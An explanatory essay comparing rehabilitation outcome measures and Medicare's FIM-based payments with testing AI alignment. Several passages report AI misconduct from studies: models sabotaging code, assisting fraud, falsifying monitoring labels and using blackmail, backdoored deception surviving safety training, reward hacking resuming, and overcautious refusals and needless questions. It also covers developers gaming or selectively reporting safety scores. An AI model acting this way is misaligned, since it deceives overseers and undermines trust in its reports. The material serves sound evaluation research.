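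Testing a model in new settings is the most direct check on whether training worked, and such tests keep revealing faults. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for AI monitoring and coached whistleblowers. A model that no longer resorts to blackmail in the older dilemmas may still do one of these things. However, failure in a new setting doesn't prove that the original training was superficial, since the new fault may have a different cause.

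Stroke patients can lose their gains over time, so trials test them again months later. A model's parameters stay the same until someone trains it again, so the equivalent way to check whether the effects of alignment training last is to repeat the safety tests after further fine-tuning.

Early chat models did badly on such checks. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues found that safety training had mainly changed the first few words of a response. If an attacker supplied the start of a compliant answer, the model often continued with the harmful content. A little fine-tuning could also undo the refusals. The researchers made models more robust by training them on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal.

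Later work has tried to change more than the opening words. Kutasov and colleagues trained some versions of a small Claude model on documents about Anthropic's principles, then put all the versions through reinforcement learning. The versions that had seen the documents kept their advantage. But this reinforcement learning used exercises meant to make models harmless, so it pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. Long training on unrelated tasks such as coding would be a harder test. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on AI agents that develop safety training, but said it had not tested whether the improvements survive extensive training of that kind.

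Durability alone does not show that a change is good. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers trained models to act maliciously in secret, and some of the deception survived safety training. An apparent improvement can also fade while training continues. Partway through one run, Yudelson and Ivanov added a stern instruction never to reward-hack. The model hacked less for a while, then returned to hacking because it still earned the reward.

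A model's internal activity can reveal differences that its answers do not show. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking with one fine-tuned without them. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but on the same prompts, an internal feature that the paper associates with a "toxic persona" was more active in the first version. After safety training, a developer could check whether such a feature had become less active or only the answers had changed. An active feature does not prove that a model would misbehave, so this evidence has to be combined with tests of the model's behavior.

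Compensation is often a good result in the clinic. A patient whose hand will not recover is better off learning to dress with the other one than waiting, although relying on the good hand too early can lead a patient to stop using the weak one. Similarly, a filter that blocks requests for weapon designs can protect the public without changing the model behind it. The filter has to cover every way people can reach the model, and it offers no protection once a developer publishes the model's parameters, because anyone can then run the model without the filter.

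## Who sets the goal and what happens when scores carry rewards

Whether dressing with one hand is a good result depends partly on what the patient wanted. A retired teacher may care only about getting dressed, while a violinist may care about regaining use of the hand. The FIM scores both patients on the same 18 items, so clinicians also use measures that let patients choose which outcomes are scored.

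### Measures that patients help to write

In the *Canadian Occupational Performance Measure* (COPM), an occupational therapist interviews the patient about self-care, productivity and leisure. Enemark Larsen, Rasmussen and Christensen (2018), in *Enhancing a Client-Centred Practice with the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure*, describe five steps:

1. The patient names everyday activities that cause difficulty and rates the importance of each from 1 to 10.
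2. The patient picks up to five of them to work on.
3. The patient rates how well they perform each one, from 1 to 10.
4. The patient rates how satisfied they are with that performance, also from 1 to 10.
5. The patient repeats both ratings later, normally after three to six months.

In *Pilot testing of the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure* (1994), which covered 268 clients, the interview took a median of 30 minutes. It can reveal disagreements between therapists and clients about goals. Enemark Larsen and colleagues cite a survey in which only 6% of therapists agreed that the therapist should set the goals, but 27% agreed that the therapist's goals differed from the client's. In one residential programme, clients wanted to return to work or school, while therapists focused on goals within the residence.

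The COPM records how patients rate themselves. *Goal Attainment Scaling* (GAS), which Kiresuk and Sherman introduced in the 1960s, compares what the patient achieves with what the patient and the clinical team expected. A score of 0 means the patient reached the expected level. Scores of +1 and +2 mean the patient did a little better or a lot better than expected, and −1 and −2 mean a little worse or a lot worse.

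Take Daniel, the invented patient with a brain injury. One of his goals is to make breakfast from a written checklist without a reminder. He and his therapist could define the levels by the number of mornings a week on which he manages it:

| Score | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mornings a week | 0 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 |

Only the number of mornings changes between levels. *Goal Attainment Scaling in Rehabilitation* (Bard-Pondarré, Villepinte and colleagues, 2023) advises changing either the quantity or the circumstances, such as the amount of prompting, but never both.

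A formula combines the goals into a single *T-score*:

*T* = 50 + 10 × Σ*wx* / √(0.7 × Σ*w*² + 0.3 × (Σ*w*)²)

Here *x* is the score on a goal, *w* is its weight, and Σ sums over all the goals. The formula assumes that scores on different goals correlate at 0.3. If clinicians' expectations are right on average, *T* should have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

Suppose Daniel has two more goals, keeping appointments and taking the bus to his brother's house. He starts at −1 for breakfast, −1 for appointments and −2 for the bus, and finishes at +1, 0 and −1. With equal weights, his *T*-score rises from 31.7 to 50. Some clinicians weight each goal by multiplying its importance to the patient by its difficulty, both rated from 0 to 3. If breakfast gets a weight of 2, appointments 6 and the bus 9, his final score is 44.7 instead of 50 because he fell short on the goal with the most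 weight.

In *Goal attainment scaling*, Turner-Stokes, Williams and Johnson (2009) used GAS with 164 patients at a British brain injury unit. Staff rated what patients actually did rather than what they were able to do. The patients fully achieved 495 of 667 goals, or 74%. Changes on the FIM could have reflected only 47% of the goals, and an extended version with 12 more items could have reflected 62%. The remaining goals included many about work, leisure and cooking. Weighting the goals made little difference to the scores.

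### Easy goals and ordinal scores

If Daniel's therapist had been more pessimistic and set every level one step lower, Daniel would have finished at +2, +1 and 0, with a *T*-score of 63.7, although he did the same things. Krasny-Pacini, Evans and colleagues (2016) report in *Proposal of criteria for appraising Goal Attainment Scales used as outcome measures* that some critics therefore call GAS a measure of how well therapists predict outcomes. In a trial, a treatment could appear to work because its patients had easier goals.

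The scores are also ordinal, like FIM ratings. Going from two mornings to three may be much harder for Daniel than going from four to five, but the formula counts each as one point. ASHA's *A Clinically Meaningful Theory of Outcome Measurement in Rehabilitation* points out that a zero also means different things for different goals, since one patient may get it for standing up and another for returning to work.

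Supporters have two main replies, the first of which is to make the goals harder to bias. Krasny-Pacini and colleagues list 17 quality criteria and discuss safeguards such as setting goals before patients are randomly assigned to treatments and having an independent examiner score the results. Tennant (a critic of raw FIM totals) and others have proposed banks of standard goals whose difficulty has already been measured. Turner-Stokes and colleagues object that patients would then have to fit their goals to the bank. Researchers often don't follow the advice on quality. Bard-Pondarré and colleagues cite a review which found that trials in children's rehabilitation met an average of only 4.7 of the 17 criteria.

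The second reply is to claim less for the score. *Engaging the hearts and minds of clinicians in outcome measurement* describes GAS as a measure of "the achievement of expectation", to be used alongside standard scales. This reply is stronger because a patient and therapist can see from a *T*-score of 50 that things went as planned, and from the FIM how much help the patient still needs.

### One assistant with three sets of goals

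Suppose a developer offers an AI assistant that drafts letters for small businesses chasing unpaid bills. The business owners who use it want their money. The customers who receive the letters don't want false threats of legal action. The developer wants to pay as few staff as possible to step in when the assistant gets stuck. All three could have a goal on the same scale:

| Score | Bills paid within 30 days | Letters with a false threat | Requests handled without staff |
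|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 70% or more | under 0.5% | 98% or more |
| +1 | 60–69% | 0.5–0.9% | 95–97% |
| 0 | 50–59% | 1–1.9% | 90–94% |
| −1 | 40–49% | 2–4.9% | 85–89% |
| −2 | under 40% | 5% or more | under 85% |

The developer tries two versions. With version A, customers pay 72% of bills, 6% of letters contain a false threat, and staff are not needed for 92% of requests, so it scores +2, −2 and 0. The figures for version B are 53%, 0.7% and 87%, which give 0, +1 and −1. Their *T*-scores depend on the weights:

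| Weights | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Owners' goal counts three times | 60.3 | 50.0 |
| Recipients' goal counts three times | 39.7 | 55.1 |

The percentages show that Version A collects more money and makes over eight times as many false threats. We can't use them to decide whose goal should count most, where zero should lie, or whether faster payment can make up for a false threat at all. Someone who thinks it can't should set a limit on false threats and leave them out of the sum.

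The formula's assumption that scores correlate at 0.3 also fits badly here. Threatening letters may get bills paid faster, so scores on these goals may tend to move in opposite directions. If the correlation were −0.3, the same results with equal weights should put *T* twice as far from 50.

In the clinic, the patient is present when the team sets the levels. The people who will receive the letters won't be present when levels are set for the assistant, and most don't know that it exists. A consumer organisation could speak for them, and debt collection law already prohibits some letters. The developer would still have to write down what it expects for recipients before it sees the results, which it would not have to do to report an average safety score.

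### Three objections to the comparison

Clinicians treat a patient for the patient's own sake, whereas developers train a model to serve other people, so no one would ask the model to pick its five most important activities. The best defense of the comparison is that functional scales already measure benefits to others. MedPAC's *Inpatient rehabilitation facility services* (2016) describes the FIM as measuring disability by the burden of care on a patient's caregivers. Developers could similarly ask users which tasks matter to them, and how well those tasks go before and after a change to the model. But a patient both chooses the goal and lives with the result, while a user's goal may affect someone else. For example, a business owner may be delighted with a letter that frightens a customer into paying a bill they don't owe. Developers can therefore borrow the method of setting goals, but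 no single person has the patient's authority to set them.

The second objection concerns independence. The FIM gives its highest rating to patients who need no help from another person, while a safe model may need to stop and ask. Reflection's Beam, which needs human approval for bank transfers, could never get the top rating on such a scale. But not all functional measures work this way. *Aligning metrics with meaning* (2025) describes a questionnaire on fitness for work, developed with the US Social Security Administration, that includes the statement "I ask for help when I need to". A GAS goal can also include seeking approval. It would be odd to say that Ruth, the patient with a spinal injury, had a worse life if she chose to have a carer dress her in ten minutes so that she had the energy to work.

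A measure that simply rewarded asking would also reward unnecessary questions, such as those in the robot experiments, where models stopped to ask how to dispose of harmless liquids. A tester could instead take the share of situations needing approval in which the model asks, and subtract the share of other situations in which it asks. This difference has the same form as Youden's *J*, but someone still has to decide which situations need approval before it can be calculated.

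The third objection is that ordinary life provides a rough standard for patients, who used to walk, wash and work, whereas people disagree about what a model should do. But people can also disagree about the standard for a patient. The clients who wanted to return to work and the therapists who concentrated on life in the residence disagreed about the purpose of treatment. The therapists' ideas of what was feasible seem to have limited joint goal-setting there, but at its best goal-setting lets patients and therapists negotiate such differences. Bard-Pondarré and colleagues describe one compromise for patients with unrealistic hopes, which sets the patient's goal at +2 and the therapist's at 0.

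For a model with a narrow job, testers can take much of the goal from existing standards. A pharmacist, for example, can say what a competent answer about drug interactions contains. Existing standards help less with a general assistant that people ask about abortion, religion or an election. Patients can settle many disputes about their own lives by deciding what they want, but nobody has the authority to decide for everyone who uses an assistant. Testers can make the dispute easier to see by publishing whose standard each score applies.

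### What happened when Medicare paid by FIM score

In January 2002 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people and some disabled people, began paying rehabilitation hospitals a set amount per discharge. It grouped patients by their main reason for treatment, age, and motor and cognitive function, which staff rated on the FIM at admission, and then sorted them into tiers by other illnesses that raise costs. Each combination of group and tier had a weight. Medicare multiplied that weight by a base rate and adjusted the result for local wages and other factors. If the base rate were $15,000, a patient with a weight of 1.2 would bring in $18,000 before adjustments, and one with a weight of 1.4, $21,000.

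Medicare therefore based its payments on a patient's expected cost, not on improvement. This made sense because a flat payment would have encouraged hospitals to turn away the most disabled patients. But the hospital's own staff supplied the ratings, and recording a patient as more disabled could raise the payment.

Comparing hospitals on quality could push ratings the same way. AAPM&R describes a national scheme that compared hospitals on five measures, three of them based on the FIM: the score at discharge, the gain since admission, and the gain per day. If Daniel's true score rose from 80 to 100 but the hospital recorded 70 at admission, it would report a gain of 30 instead of 20. Carter and Tabor (2019) warn in *Evaluating patient functional assessment data reported by post-acute care providers* that such incentives may make outcomes appear better than they are.

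MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, looked for signs of this in 2013 data. It ranked rehabilitation hospitals and units by profit margin and compared their staff's ratings of patients with records from the patients' preceding stays in ordinary hospitals. Patients at high-margin facilities had been less severely ill on average during those earlier stays, but rehabilitation staff rated them as more disabled. According to MedPAC's *Evaluating patient functional assessment*, stroke patients without paralysis at high-margin facilities had the same motor score as paralysed stroke patients at low-margin ones.

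Of the stroke patients admitted to the most profitable fifth of facilities, 22% had no paralysis, compared with 8% at the least profitable fifth. The most profitable facilities may also have selected patients who were cheaper to treat than expected for their payment group. A hospital could profit this way without misreporting any scores.

None of this proves that staff falsified ratings, and MedPAC (2018) called the evidence of inconsistent assessment "not definitive". Records from the earlier hospital stay list diagnoses and intensive care but not whether someone could dress or climb stairs, so MedPAC couldn't check the FIM scores directly. Lower costs also explained much of the difference in profit. Still, the mismatch appeared across several kinds of patients, and MedPAC recommended reviewing medical records at facilities with unusual patterns.

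In October 2019 Medicare replaced the FIM in these payments with Section GG, a set of self-care and mobility items meant to make assessments comparable across rehabilitation hospitals, nursing homes and home care. The Federation of American Hospitals (FAH, 2020) worried that staff might code the new items less accurately than the familiar FIM. It also objected that the proposed weights for some activities, including eating, differed from those used with the FIM.

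Changing the scale did not remove the incentive because providers still rated their own patients. MedPAC's *Report to the Congress* (2024) again found evidence of different coding practices and warned that mismatches between payments and costs could encourage facilities to admit some kinds of patients over others. Nursing homes had a similar experience when Medicare switched in 2019 from paying them largely by the amount of therapy to paying them based on patients' characteristics. Therapy minutes then fell significantly while patients' recorded needs "went way up", the health policy researcher David Grabowski told fellow MedPAC members, according to McKnight's. Judging by hospital claims, he thought very little of the increase was real.

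### Therapy that the FIM did not credit

Paying for improvement would have a different drawback. In *Value-based Rehabilitation Requires the Right Ruler*, Heinemann discusses a study of 763 adults with brain injuries who stayed at one rehabilitation hospital between 2012 and 2017. Patients who spent more time practising everyday activities gained faster on the FIM's self-care items, but those who spent more time on bed mobility, such as rolling over and sitting up, gained more slowly on its mobility items.

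The researchers suggested that practising in bed may be clinically necessary but produce gains that the FIM does not detect. Patients who need to practise rolling over are also likely to be more severely disabled, which could explain their slow gains on any scale. The study therefore can't show how much benefit the FIM missed. A hospital paid by FIM gain would still have a reason to cut bed practice, even if that practice spared a carer from turning the patient at night.

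An AI developer could make the same mistake. If a test gives credit only for refusing, developers have no reason to teach a model to explain a danger or find a safe way to do what the user wants. OpenAI's older refusal training had this effect until the company changed the reward.

### When safety scores affect a release

A developer that tests its own model has a conflict of interest much like that of a hospital rating its own patients. Companies use test results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and customers and governments may want the results too. A July 2025 US executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality", which gives sellers a reason to want good scores on tests of bias. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate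 them, including with adversarial tests. Neither the order nor the Act sets a passing score on a particular benchmark, so the link between score and reward is looser than it was under Medicare.

Sometimes the incentive is to score low. On a test of dangerous capability, a low score may let a company release a model with fewer safeguards, so the company has little reason to test thoroughly what the model can do. Hospitals had a similar interest in low scores at admission.

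The clearest documented case of a company submitting a model tailored to a ranking concerns popularity, not safety. In April 2025 Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model by citing its high rank on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one Meta released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the release. Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even without special tuning, and would do so on a safety test too. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest would on average be about 4 points too high.

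There is better evidence that gaming safety scores would work than that companies do it deliberately. Kutasov and colleagues raised a score by training on near-copies of the test, but they did this as an experiment and reported that it did not help more broadly. Google penalized written reasoning by accident. A company could also choose whichever scorer gave its model the best score, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison of scorers does not show that any company has done so.

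Selective reporting is harder to rule out. For example, Anthropic's public risk report omitted examples that lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring. Companies can have legitimate reasons to withhold such material, and Anthropic did show it to METR, but someone who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view. Cotra's complaint about gamed benchmarks also applies here. Few cases of gaming have been proven, which may mean that gaming is rare or that few people are in a position to detect it.

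MedPAC could compare ratings with records from the earlier hospital stay, which did not depend on the rehabilitation staff's assessments. Similarly, an outside tester can check a developer's scores by testing the model on prompts the developer has never seen and by having another judge rescore a sample of the stored responses. Statistical checks may also help. *Aligning metrics with meaning* explains how software can flag people who report trouble with easy tasks but none with hard ones. A model that passes the hardest prompts in a published test but fails easier new ones would also be suspect, although the new prompts might cover a different subject.

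MedPAC also questioned whether Medicare should base payments on function at all, because the ratings are "firmly in a provider's control" (June 2019 report, quoted in Home Health Line). Medicare could rely more on diagnoses and age, which are harder to adjust, although the nursing homes' experience suggests that recorded diagnoses can drift too. An AI regulator can't rely on comparable facts about a model, because its size and training cost reveal little about how it behaves. The regulator has to use behavioural tests, so it matters a good deal who runs them and whether the developer knows the prompts in advance.
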